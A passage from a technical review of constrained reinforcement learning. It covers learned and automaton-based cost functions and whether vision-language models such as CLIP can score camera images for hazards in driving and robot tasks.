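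*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) uses even less information. A person or program only accepts or rejects a trajectory, or part of one, and the system is given neither the cost function nor the limit. A network estimates the probability that the agent hasn't yet broken the rule, and the cost of a step is the negative logarithm of the factor by which the step multiplies that probability. A step that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.50 has a cost of $-\log(0.50/0.95)\approx0.64$, and a step that leaves it unchanged has zero cost.

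The probability in this method can never rise, because Low and colleagues assume that later actions can't undo a violation. That suits the health-points rule, where water doesn't revive a dead agent. But the probability describes only what has already happened, so a perfect estimator would keep it at 1 until the fatal step and then put the whole cost there, which is the sparse cost again. When Low and colleagues compared the learned costs with the hidden true ones, the learned costs did typically peak near the violation, so the method is better at locating a violation than at predicting one.

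Unlike TTCT, *TraCeS* compares its method with agents that received a true cost at every step. Learned costs had no clear advantage over true ones. Policies trained on learned costs stayed within the limit of 25 in all eight tasks of the main results. PPO-Lagrangian with true costs slightly exceeded the limit in three tasks, which Low and colleagues attribute to the multiplier's familiar oscillation, but it earned more reward in seven. Learning the costs took between about 2,700 and 5,800 labeled trajectories per task. A simulator can easily label that many, but it would be a lot of work for a person. However, a small study with human labels needed only 100 for each training run.

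### Keeping the history in an automaton

TTCT at first recognized violations better as trajectories grew longer, but beyond a certain length its accuracy fell slightly. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the transformer's difficulty in capturing the whole trajectory. They trained TTCT on trajectories of 200 steps, but a rule can span many more. One of their examples forbids staying in a gas area for more than five minutes, because the gas mask will fail. A robot that chooses ten actions a second would take 3,000 steps in that time.

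An automaton, like those that Quint and colleagues compiled from formal rules, doesn't have this problem, because its state stays the same until an event changes it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always" ($G$) and "eventually" ($F$) to ordinary logic. The rule against lava after grass becomes

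$$G(\text{grass}\rightarrow G\,\neg\text{lava})$$

or, in words, "always, if the agent is on grass, then from there on it is never on lava". Software compiles the formula into an automaton, which settles whether there is a violation, but the cost can still arrive late. In the driving tests, the policy also received the automaton's state, which should make credit assignment easier, since a cost critic can learn that "grass already touched" is a more dangerous state to be in.

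In a task where a robot moves among colored zones, PPO-Lagrangian without the automaton earned the highest reward, 23.2 against about 18 with it, but had a violation cost of 57 because it ignored the order of events. The driving results are less clear. The stricter version of the new method had a collision rate of 0.14, compared with 0.26 for plain PPO, but with three training runs each and a spread of about 0.11, the ranges overlap. A loosely constrained version that penalized only collisions completed about as many routes as the best version with temporal rules. Most of the driving rules cover events such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road, which need little memory, so the driving task was not much of a test of the automaton.

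Somebody still has to write the formula, but language models can now do much of that. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) describes AutoSafeLTL, in which a fine-tuned model translates a sentence into LTL. A formal check then compares the formula with given safety constraints, and if the check finds a counterexample, a larger model interprets it to guide a new attempt. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses a model to write a whole automaton from a description, along with the code that recognizes the relevant events. Its automata define rewards for completing tasks, but an automaton could also encode a prohibition.

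For the health-points rule, such an automaton would need 21 states, one for each number of points from 0 to 20, provided that water can't raise the agent's health above 20. If a model mistakenly swapped the damage from lava and grass, the automaton would contain the wrong numbers, and a person checking the code could find them. In TTCT, the same mistake would be hard to see because it would be encoded in an embedding.

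## How do vision-language models turn camera images into costs?

A text-based labeler can compare a rule with "the agent is on lava" only because someone's code has already detected the lava and described it in words. Camera images don't come with such descriptions, but a vision-language model (VLM), which has learned from images and text together, can compare the image itself with words. Nobody has to write a descriptor or divide the scene into labeled cells. However, the VLM has to recognize the hazard as well as understand the words, and a failure at either can produce a wrong cost.

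### Scoring an image against a caption

Much of this work uses CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings of the same length. The researchers trained both encoders with a contrastive loss on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of a new image and any caption measures how well the caption matches the image, with no further training.

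CLIP matches images with descriptions, so someone has to rewrite each rule as a description of its violation, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The original rule, "Do not hit the barrier", would probably match any picture of a barrier, whether or not a car was touching it. In Lou and colleagues' system, GPT-3.5 rewrote each rule in a similar way. In the driving systems that use CLIP, researchers write the captions in advance, so the agent no longer gets its rule from a user.

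CLIP first supplied rewards rather than costs. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid with a single sentence for each task, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward was the similarity between that sentence and the current image. A second caption, "a humanoid robot", could serve as a baseline:

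$$R=1-\tfrac12\,\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,s+(1-\alpha)\,s-g\rVert^2$$

Here $s$ and $g$ are the embeddings of the image and the goal caption, both of length 1. $L$ is the line through the embeddings of the two captions, and $\mathrm{proj}_L\,s$ is the point on $L$ closest to $s$. With $\alpha=0$, the formula gives the cosine similarity of $s$ and $g$. A larger $\alpha$ removes more of what the captions don't distinguish, such as the color of the floor.

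The humanoid learned five of eight tasks with a 100% success rate, including kneeling and doing the splits. It managed "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. In a simpler task, where a car had to reach the top of a hill, training failed with the original line drawing but worked once the hill and the car had realistic textures. CLIP would probably also do poorly with a schematic grid like HazardWorld's, although that grid suited POLCO well.

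Driving is hard to specify in one sentence because much of the task is avoiding things that must not happen. *VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a positive and a negative description. Its reward adds the image's weighted similarity to the positive description, subtracts its weighted similarity to the negative one, and combines the result with measurements of the vehicle's state. The paper reports a 10.5% lower collision rate and 104.6% higher route completion than earlier methods in the CARLA driving simulator. But the method has no cost budget. Looking dangerous only lowers the reward, so the car can still earn more reward overall by taking risks, like the agent that crosses the lava for the key.

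### A race car with two scores

*Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) adds CLIP to constrained training. Its method, VLM-Safe-RL, trains a simulated race car in FormulaOne, a task from the Safety-Gymnasium collection of safety benchmarks. The simulator assigns a cost of 1 to each step in which the car touches a barrier or cone. Each episode has 1,000 steps and lasts 40 seconds, so the budget of 25 allows one second of contact. At racing speed, it is too late to brake by the time the car incurs its first cost, so Tetteh and Fleming hoped to use CLIP to detect crashes before they happened.

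They used a small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, as a frozen model. It compares each camera image with four safe captions, such as "the racecar is following the racing line smoothly", and four dangerous ones. The danger score is the average similarity to the dangerous captions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$c^{\text{vlm}}=\frac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{\cos(\text{image},\text{caption}_n)+1}{2}$$

If the four similarities are 0.24, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.16, their average is 0.20 and the danger score is 0.60. The safe score is calculated the same way from the other captions. Because the two scores are separate, both can be high, for example when a car is well centered on the track but heading for a barrier. The policy drives using 64 numbers, which include the car's speed and distance readings, and never receives the image.

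The safe score adds a small bonus to the reward. The danger score enters the update of the Lagrange multiplier, as an average $\bar c^{\text{vlm}}$ over a batch of training steps:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\ \lambda+\eta_1(J_C-H)+\eta_2(\bar c^{\text{vlm}}-\tau)\Big)$$

The first added term is the usual one, for true cost over budget. The second raises the multiplier when the average danger score is above a threshold $\tau$. Tetteh and Fleming set $\eta_1=0.035$, $\eta_2=0.01$ and $\tau=0.5$. Suppose the multiplier is 0.5, the car averages 40 steps of contact and the average danger score is 0.60. Then

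$$\lambda=0.5+0.035\times(40-25)+0.01\times(0.60-0.50)=0.5+0.525+0.001=1.026$$

Without CLIP, the result would be 1.025. Even a danger score of 1 at every step would add only 0.005, as much as one extra step of contact every seven episodes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, by the same researchers, gives a version of the update with an even weaker danger term and reports that the term had a negligible effect on the multiplier.

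The threshold is also easy to exceed. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of zero, so the term raises the multiplier whenever the images are, on average, slightly similar to the dangerous captions. Because the update uses an average, the order of the scores has no effect, and the update can't respond to a particular approaching barrier.

The simulator's contact sensor still defines the constraint. $J_C$, which must stay within the budget of 25, counts real contacts and does not include CLIP's scores. In Lou and colleagues' system, the predicted cost replaced the true cost during training. Here the pretrained model only assists, and the constraint could not be applied without the simulator's cost.

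### Which part made the difference?

On the hardest of the three tracks, with large barriers in the racing line, the average results at the end of training were:

| Method | Logged return | Cost (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 1.3 | 269.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.7 | 55.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with safe-score bonus | 63.8 | 40.7 |
| Bonus and danger term | 63.8 | 40.2 |
| Bonus, danger term and confidence gate | 31.8 | 22.5 |

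The confidence gate is meant to reduce CLIP's influence on ambiguous images. It depends on the margin $m$, which is the similarity to the safe captions minus the similarity to the dangerous ones:

$$\kappa=\big|\,2\sigma(s(m-c))-1\,\big|$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in TTCT. The midpoint $c$ is the median margin of a car driving at random, and $s$ sets how sharply the gate opens. At the midpoint, $\sigma$ is 0.5, so $\kappa$ is 0 and CLIP has no influence. If $s(m-c)=1.1$, then $\sigma$ is 0.75 and $\kappa$ is 0.5.

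Tetteh and Fleming highlight the last row because only it combines a substantial return with an average cost within budget. Four of its five training runs stayed within the limit. But the logged return includes the safe-score bonus, as they point out in a later paper. The bonus is 0.1 times the safe score, so a score of 0.6 at every step adds $0.1\times0.6\times1{,}000=60$ points in an episode, nearly all of the 63.8. If the gate lets through half of the bonus on average, 30 points remain, close to the 31.8 in the last row. The returns may therefore reveal very little about how well the car drives.

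The danger term lowered the average cost from 40.7 to 40.2, a difference that was not statistically significant in Tetteh and Fleming's own test. They report that the multiplier rose faster with the term and attribute this to CLIP's early warning, but the term looks far too small to have that effect. The two runs also have different collisions as soon as their policies differ, which could easily explain the faster rise.

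Cost dropped sharply when the gate was added. According to the later paper, the gate scales only the reward bonus, not the danger score. So if the car did drive more safely, it was probably because its reward changed.

In a matched comparison, replacing CLIP with the larger Qwen2-VL-7B raised the cost from 30.5 to 45.5 and reduced the logged return from 48.4 to 8.2. In MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, Tetteh and Fleming counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the budget. The full method reduced catastrophes from 41% of episodes to 26% in medium traffic, but increased them from 30% to 35% in easy traffic and barely changed them in hard traffic. They saw the medium-traffic result as the best evidence for early warning, because merging cars are visible for a while before they collide. The later paper did not reproduce that result, with catastrophe rates of 26%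 without CLIP and 28% with it. It also found no sign that the danger score rises before a collision.

### A score for roads that don't exist

VLM-Safe-RL scores images of what has already happened, but Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-SAFE*, tried to apply a VLM's judgment to what might happen next. Their driving policy learns offline from recordings of trained agents driving in CARLA. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen gives each recorded front-camera image a safety score from 0 to 1. As reference points, the prompt assigns 1.0 to an empty highway, 0.7 to typical city traffic, 0.3 to a red light and at most 0.1 to an imminent crash.

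A world model, a network that predicts the results of a sequence of actions, then learns from the same recordings. It predicts the next view of the road, the reward, the cost and the safety score that Qwen would have given. The policy trains on imagined sequences of 16 steps. Qwen does not score these sequences, which saves a great deal of computation but adds a second source of error. The world model also works from a bird's-eye view, so it has to estimate from that view the score Qwen would have given the view through the windshield.

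The safety score controls how much the policy learns from reward in each state. An action $a$ in state $s$ has the weight

$$w=\big(\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\,\alpha(s)\big)\,e^{\beta A(s,a)}$$

Here $\alpha(s)$ is the safety score and $A(s,a)$ measures how much more reward the action brings than is typical in that state. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this advantage counts, and $\epsilon$ lets the policy keep learning a little in dangerous states. With $\epsilon=0.1$, an empty highway has a factor of 1. Qwen gave a score of 0.35 to an image in the paper that shows a slow car approaching a red light. The factor there is $0.1+0.9\times0.35=0.415$, so the policy learns less than half as much from a rewarding action as it would on the empty highway.

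Because $\alpha$ depends only on the state, braking and accelerating at that red light have the same factor. Qu and colleagues prove that the score never changes which of two actions has the greater weight. The preference for braking therefore has to come from the cost, which is again hand-written. It combines collisions, estimated time to collision, distance to other objects and lane departures, and a Lagrange multiplier limits it as usual.

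The hand-written cost is also used to correct the VLM's scores. Qwen's scores generally fell as the true risk rose, but could be unexpectedly high when a collision was happening or about to happen. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to recognize accidents and to impacts from behind, which a front camera can't show. They capped the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator's cost was above 0.9, so the system relies on the simulator in the situations where a safety label matters most.

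Adding the safety score to a constrained world model lowered the average cost in all six groups of driving tasks, for example from 21.6 to 18.8 on a four-lane road and from 46.4 to 42.1 in navigation, but the spread between runs was often larger than the improvement. On the four-lane road, the policy reached its destination in only 20% of episodes. Conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method without a world model, did so in 59%, with an average cost of 24.4. Some of the lower cost may reflect trips that ended early.

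### Where do robot policies get their costs?

In all these systems, the pretrained model evaluates images and a separate network chooses the actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) instead controls the robot directly, turning camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the mug" into movements. Because a VLA already handles language, it might seem a natural place to add written constraints.

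*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the best-known constrained method for these models, doesn't use language that way. It treats the fine-tuning of a VLA as a CMDP. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), traces the costs to safety predicates, which are conditions the researchers designed in advance. SafeVLA's benchmark covers five kinds of hazard for a household robot: corners, blind spots, collections of fragile objects, critical points and dangerous equipment. The instruction specifies what the robot should fetch, but adding "and stay away from the stove" would not create a new cost.

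*SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the designed conditions with a learned predictor. A small network takes the current state of a video world model and the robot's next eight movements, and predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each movement. Its training data included 1,500 simulated recordings for each group of tasks, and half of the recordings contained collisions. The policy then trains in the video model, where its mistakes don't break anything.

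The cost of an imagined attempt is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities, with a budget of 0.2. Four movements with a collision probability of 0.8 and no risk elsewhere give a cost of $4\times0.8/16=0.2$, which equals the budget. On new data, the predictor ranked a collision step above a safe one 91% to 97% of the time. The trained robot finished its task without a collision in 53% of episodes, compared with 45% for SafeVLA's method. When the obstacles were in unfamiliar positions, both rates were just under 50%.

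The simulator supplies the ground truth one stage earlier, much as it did for POLCO's interpreter. The labels record only whether contact occurred, so a light touch and a hard collision count the same. The predictor takes no sentence as input, so a different rule would require new labels and a new predictor.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) came closer to replacing the simulator with a language-based judgment. Qwen3-VL-8B scores each image from 0 to 1 on several narrow questions. For a wheeled robot, the questions are about the distance to the nearest obstacle, whether the robot is heading toward it, whether they are touching, how much of the obstacle is hidden and how little room is left. The severity is the weighted sum of these scores, with weights of 5, 4, 5, 2 and 3. Scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.6 give a severity of $4+2+0+1+1.8=8.8$ out of a possible 19. For the household tasks,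 the questions cover SafeVLA's five kinds of hazard.

Tayal and Nambi decide what severity counts as unsafe using one true label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. They copy this label to every image in the episode and fit a curve that converts severity into a margin, positive for safe and negative for unsafe. This takes much less labeling than assigning a cost to every step, but if an episode ends in a collision, its harmless beginning is labeled unsafe too.

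A second network uses the margins to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation, like the danger value in PROCO. Where it can, the policy learns only from the reward, and elsewhere it learns only to get back to safety. To test the labels separately, Tayal and Nambi kept this method and replaced the VLM's margins with a plain signal for collision or no collision. Success means reaching the goal without any violation:

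| Task | Success, collision signal | Success, VLM | Cost, collision signal | Cost, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

With the VLM's labels, the robot succeeded more often in three of the four tasks, but its average cost more than doubled in two of them. Tayal and Nambi explain that a plain collision signal gives no information until the robot hits something, which makes the policy too cautious. A graded label can help with that even if it is inaccurate. These labels were weak shortly before contact, when they were most needed. For images of the wheeled robot at that stage, the best set of questions ranked an unsafe image above a safe one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

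## Does a high danger score mean that the model has seen the hazard?

VLM-Safe-RL, which adds CLIP's scores to the training of a race car, assumes that an image similar to "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" shows a car about to crash. A lower collision rate can't confirm this. Suppose the score indicates danger whenever the car is at an angle to the track, whether or not there is a barrier in the picture. Cars at an angle often crash, so a policy trained on the score would learn to keep straight and hit fewer barriers. But the score would give no warning of a barrier directly ahead of a well-aligned car. Distinguishing this score from a real hazard detector requires testing it separately from the policy it trains.

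When Tetteh and Fleming introduced the method in June 2026, they claimed that CLIP detects danger before the collision. Their only direct evidence was a graph of one episode, in which the danger score rose several steps before the first cost. They tested the claim properly in two papers, in September and October, and withdrew most of it.

### Fewer catastrophes but no warning

The September paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, compares policies trained with and without CLIP in four settings. The table gives the share of episodes that were catastrophes, with a cost more than four times the budget:

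| Setting | Without CLIP | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet Safety-Gym, car | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

Catastrophes became rarer in the hard setting, which has the densest traffic and the largest maps, and they fell in nine of the ten pairs of training runs. The size of the effect is less certain, because repeating the same training from scratch changed the catastrophe rate there by 8.2 points. Some of the safer cars may also have driven very little, since 28.6% of hard episodes with CLIP had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

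In June, the improvement was in medium traffic, with hardly any in hard traffic. The June evaluation ran 20 episodes per policy in a simulator that kept running between episodes and drew new random traffic each time. The second evaluation ran 50 episodes per policy with fixed traffic and a fresh simulator for each episode. The two evaluations also tested different policies, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one difference. Neither evaluation used new roads, although the June paper described its scenarios as held out. When a scenario number is too high for the pool, MetaDrive divides it by the pool size and uses the remainder, so in a pool of 10,000, scenario 10,007 is scenario 7 from the training pool.

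To test directly for early warning, Tetteh and Fleming used 360 episodes on the hardest race track. For each step without contact, they recorded whether contact followed within a set number of steps, from 1 to 40. They then calculated how often a score was higher on a step that led to contact than on one that didn't. The danger score was higher in only 20% to 46% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, so it was usually lower before contact. The step number alone did better, at 51% to 61%, because contacts were slightly more common late in an episode.

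A low danger score before a crash contradicts the June claim, but the safe score was also low, as it would be if CLIP had detected the danger. The test was designed to find rising scores, so it didn't settle whether a falling score could serve as a warning. The researchers also tried reversing the confidence value that gates the bonus. The reversed value predicted contact within 20 or 40 steps at best 58% of the time, just short of the 60% they had required in advance.

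The race track was also a poor place to measure safety. In 1,000 evaluation episodes, no policy completed even the first of the route's seven stages, and the policies with the lowest costs had mostly just moved less.

### Scoring drivers that never receive the score

In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) later audited the score using policies trained without CLIP. They scored the images only after running the policies, so the score could not influence where the car went or when it crashed.

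The audit tracks the confidence gate's value, $\kappa$, which depends on how much more closely the image matches the safe captions than the dangerous ones. From the driver's viewpoint, this margin was positive on 99% of steps, and when it is positive, $\kappa$ rises and falls with it under the settings used here. A drop in $\kappa$ then means that the image has moved away from the safe captions relative to the dangerous ones, and a hazard detector should show such a drop before a crash.

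Three policies drove 180 episodes, which included 130 contacts preceded by at least 20 contact-free steps. Tetteh and Fleming compared $\kappa$ at 5, 10 and 15 steps before each contact with its value at contact-free moments in the same episode. $\kappa$ began to fall about 20 steps (0.8 seconds) before contact and was on average 0.160 lower than at the contact-free moments. It then stayed at about that level as the contact approached.

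Cars that are about to crash tend to be near barriers, so the drop might only reflect distance. To check, the researchers matched each image before a contact with contact-free images in which the nearest hazard was at a similar distance. Some versions of this comparison also matched the hazard's direction or the time until the car would reach it. The drop was still between 0.131 and 0.153, so $\kappa$ contains some information about coming contacts that the position of the nearest hazard doesn't explain.

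$\kappa$ fell less when a hazard was close, but it should have fallen most then if that information came from seeing the barrier. It fell by 1.37 within-episode standard deviations when the nearest hazard was in the farthest third of distances and by 0.34 when it was in the closest third, where the interval includes zero. It fell by 1.80 when no hazard was within 45 degrees of straight ahead and by 0.79 when one was.

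The figure of 1.80 comes from only eight episodes, and the researchers did not test whether the differences between the groups were statistically significant. FormulaOne also assigns a cost to hitting the track walls. If the recorded distances were measured only to the barriers, some of the "far" cases may be cars about to hit a wall.

### A racecar made of cheese

The caption experiments don't depend on those distances. Tetteh and Fleming kept the images and the encoder the same and replaced the four safe captions with other sentences. The table shows how the average similarity changed before contact, again in standard deviations:

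| Captions | Example | Change before contact | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safe | "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely" | −0.527 | −0.865 to −0.191 |
| Negated safe | "the racecar is not centered on the track and is not driving safely" | −0.507 | −0.844 to −0.170 |
| Absurd | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.363 | −0.732 to +0.004 |
| Unrelated | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.441 | +0.031 to +0.857 |

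Before a crash, the image became less similar to a caption about a car that is not driving safely, when it should have become more similar. The drop was almost the same as for the original caption, so the word "not" made hardly any difference. The same insensitivity was useful in Lou and colleagues' text-based labeler, but here it means that the score can't reflect the captions' meaning as statements about safety.

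The results for individual captions support the same conclusion. The largest drop, 0.532, was for the caption that describes the car as "off the track and unsafe", which should have matched better as the car got into trouble. The two captions that mention a collision but not the track showed no clear change.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score measures how much an image resembles the scene all eight captions share, a racecar on a track. When a car drifts off its line, the track slides out of the driver's view and the image becomes less similar to every caption, whether or not a barrier is in sight. Such cars often crash soon afterward, so the score falls before contact even though it doesn't detect what the car will hit.

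They tested this with a score that can't distinguish safe from dangerous at all. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, $\bar t_+$ and $\bar t_-$ are the average embeddings of the safe and dangerous captions, and $\bar t$ is the average of all eight, the two scores are

$$m(x)=f(x)\cdot(\bar t_+-\bar t_-)\qquad u(x)=f(x)\cdot\bar t$$

The margin $m$ cancels whatever the safe and dangerous groups have in common, and $u$ keeps only this shared part. For example, if the safe average is (4, 1) and the dangerous average is (4, −1), their difference is (0, 2) and their overall average is (4, 0). If an image then moves from (3, 1) to (2, 1), $u$ falls from 12 to 8 but $m$ stays at 2.

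On images from nine policies, $m$ fell by 0.580 before contact and $u$ by 0.422, or 73% as much. A score computed without any concept of danger would therefore have given nearly three quarters of the signal. The 73% is not the share of the margin's fall caused by the shared scene, since the margin contains none of the shared part.

Sorting the captions into safe and dangerous makes some difference. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight captions into two groups of four, the real division gave the third-largest drop. But the two divisions with larger drops mixed safe and dangerous captions. Simple image statistics also changed before contact. In a smaller comparison, edge density in the picture, which involves no language, fell about 60% as much as the margin, and the data did not establish that the margin was better.

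### Other cameras

A score that depends on the scene should also depend on the camera. Tetteh and Fleming rendered the same moments from four viewpoints, so that the driving and the contacts were identical. They did this for the race car and for two other Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each with its own captions. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero:

| Task | Driver's view | Chase camera | Near overhead | Far overhead |
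|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | −0.447* | −0.140 | −0.080 | −0.049 |
| CarButton1 | −0.217* | −0.149* | −0.223* | −0.121 |
| PointGoal1 | −0.001 | +0.049 | −0.580* | −0.362* |

The race-car figures come from ten policies. The drop in the driver's view was 0.800 with only the first three policies, and it is smaller with all ten.

The driver's view was not the informative one everywhere, although the researchers had predicted it would be. In PointGoal1 the hazards are flat discs on the floor, almost invisible from the ground but obvious from above, which suggested that the best camera is the one that shows the hazard. The researchers tested this by making the discs 30 times taller. The robot can pass through the discs, so its path stayed exactly the same. The advantage did not shift detectably toward the driver's view, so there is still no rule for choosing a camera in advance.

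The MetaDrive images were taken from above, and in that environment the danger score did not change at any point before or after 416 contacts. The June paper, which gave the explanation about merging cars, had described the images as front-facing dashboard camera views.

All of these tests use simulated images. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, applied a similar CLIP score to 2,000 real road photographs. The score is a photograph's similarity to the best-matching hazardous caption minus its similarity to the best-matching safe one, and a positive score counts as a hazard. Adding motion blur reversed the classification of 24% of the photographs, mostly from hazardous to safe. Covering part of the picture reversed it for 18%, mostly from safe to hazardous. The photographs had no hazard labels, so the test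 measures how unstable the classifications are but not how often the original ones were correct.

### A larger encoder behaves differently

The strongest evidence against the danger score comes from the small ViT-B/32, the encoder VLM-Safe-RL uses. With the larger ViT-L/14 and the same captions, the danger score rose by 0.84 standard deviations before contact, and the result held in all 200 repetitions with different comparison points. The safe score didn't clearly change. If the images were only starting to look less like a racetrack, they should have become less similar to both groups of captions, so the score from ViT-L/14 looks more like a hazard detector.

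Part of the difference comes from the captions. The average safe caption and the average dangerous caption have a cosine similarity of 0.962 in the small encoder, compared with 0.913 in the larger one. When the captions are as similar as they are in the small encoder, one score can't rise much while the other falls. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the eight captions with two short labels that are less similar, "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision", the danger score rose in the small encoder as well.

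They also tried Qwen2-VL-7B, which generates text. They asked it whether the image shows what each caption describes and recorded the probability of "yes". Its danger score rose by 0.29, but the increase was clear in only 72% of the repetitions. They did not repeat the tests of negated captions or of near and far hazards with either larger model, so it is still unknown whether ViT-L/14 detects barriers.

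### A placebo for the policy

If the score doesn't detect hazards, something else must explain the drop in catastrophes in hard traffic. Tetteh and Fleming trained new policies in hard traffic under four conditions. The first had no CLIP bonus, and the second had the bonus scaled by the real confidence. The third fixed the confidence at 0.85, its usual average. The fourth used confidence values recorded in a different episode, which varied as smoothly as the real ones but were unrelated to the current image.

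| Confidence | Training runs | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No CLIP bonus | 10 | 28.1% |
| Real | 10 | 19.2% |
| Fixed at 0.85 | 15 | 17.6% |
| From another episode | 15 | 21.0% |

The fixed value did as well as the real one. Its advantage over no bonus was statistically significant (p = 0.036), which shows that the improvement is possible without a confidence value that responds to the image. The difference between the fixed and real values was not significant (p = 0.71), but the experiment had too few runs to reliably detect differences smaller than about 13 points, so it can't show that the two are equivalent.

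The placebo may not have removed CLIP completely, because the bonus in the September version of the method also depends on the safe score, which fixing the confidence would not change. But CLIP's scores vary little. On the race track, the standard deviation of the danger score was 1% of its average. If the safe score is similarly steady, the car received nearly the same small bonus at every step, which rewards longer episodes. That could favor slow driving and would fit the many September episodes with no cost and little reward.

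### Do the models of 2026 do better?

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, fall 2026) tested ten models that are newer than CLIP and can reason about an image. Each model answered 300 questions. For each one, it was given camera images of a robot at work, the robot's current state and its next 16 or 20 commands, and had to say whether carrying out the commands would cause a hazard within about a second. The correct answer was yes in 100 cases. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe cases passed) of 73.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-6-Astra scored 72.5%, Gemini 4 Argon 70.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 63.3%.

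One group of 21 questions resembles the October audit on a smaller scale. In each question, the robot makes the same cut with a knife, and whether the cut is dangerous depends only on where a person's hand is. Eight models caught all seven dangerous cuts, so a test of those cuts alone would have given all eight a perfect score. But seven of them also flagged at least 12 of the 14 safe cuts, because they were responding to the knife rather than to the position of the hand. The eighth, Gemini 4 Argon, flagged only two safe cuts.

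The full test also requires a model to predict the arms' movement from lists of joint angles, in addition to recognizing danger. GPT-6-Astra reached 81.0% when Shan and colleagues added a predicted image of the outcome, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labeling rules and a few examples. A cost labeler that scores a step after it has happened would not need to predict the movement.

Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested recognition more directly in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*. They showed GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 short simulated clips of a robot sharing a home with a person. The first task was to say whether the robot was touching the person, something else or nothing. The second was to say whether a collision was about to happen. On the first task, the best model's F1 score, averaged over the three answers,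 was 56%, compared with 74% for a human expert. The expert also had trouble with light contact between the robot and the furniture, because no camera showed the robot's whole body, so some of the errors come from the images rather than the models.

Near misses were hard for the models too. When given color images from the robot's and the person's viewpoints, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 77% of the clips where the two came close but did not touch. An overhead map of their movements reduced this to 34%, but made the model worse at recognizing contact that was already happening. So the best viewpoint depended on the task, as it had for CLIP.

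### Judges fitted to their own hazards

Training a model on labeled hazards helps much more than choosing a larger one. Shan and colleagues labeled about 25,000 short stretches of robot movement by running them, mostly in simulation, and recording collisions, falls and slips. Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model, reached 91.1% on the 300 questions after fine-tuning on this data. Safe-Guard, a network with only 1.7 million parameters, reached 94.2%.

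On four tasks missing from the training data, the same two judges fell to 73.7% and 75.9%, and the general models nearly caught up. On a sample of 200 cases from those tasks, GPT-6-Astra with all the extra information scored 74.4%, against 77.0% for a version of Safe-Guard. Most of a fitted judge's advantage was therefore specific to the tasks and hazards in its training data.

Driving research has found a similar benefit from labels. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17,479 descriptions of driving videos improved its prediction of collisions on three outside benchmarks. On one benchmark, the chance of ranking a dangerous clip above a safe one rose from 64% to 88%. A smaller language model trained on 479,214 clips still did worse than a specialized video model. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*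 (2026) keeps a pretrained video encoder frozen, as VLM-Safe-RL does, but adds a small collision detector trained on labeled driving clips. This ties the output to collisions rather than to how closely an image matches a caption.

The output of POLCO's constraint interpreter was tied to the hazard from the start, because the interpreter was trained on correct maps. Responding to the general look of the grid instead of the lava would have raised its error in every example. But it could identify only lava, water and grass. CLIP can score an image against a caption about ice without further training, but finding out what the score depends on requires labeled images of ice, including some where the ice is harmless.

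## What happens to the policy when the cost labels are wrong?

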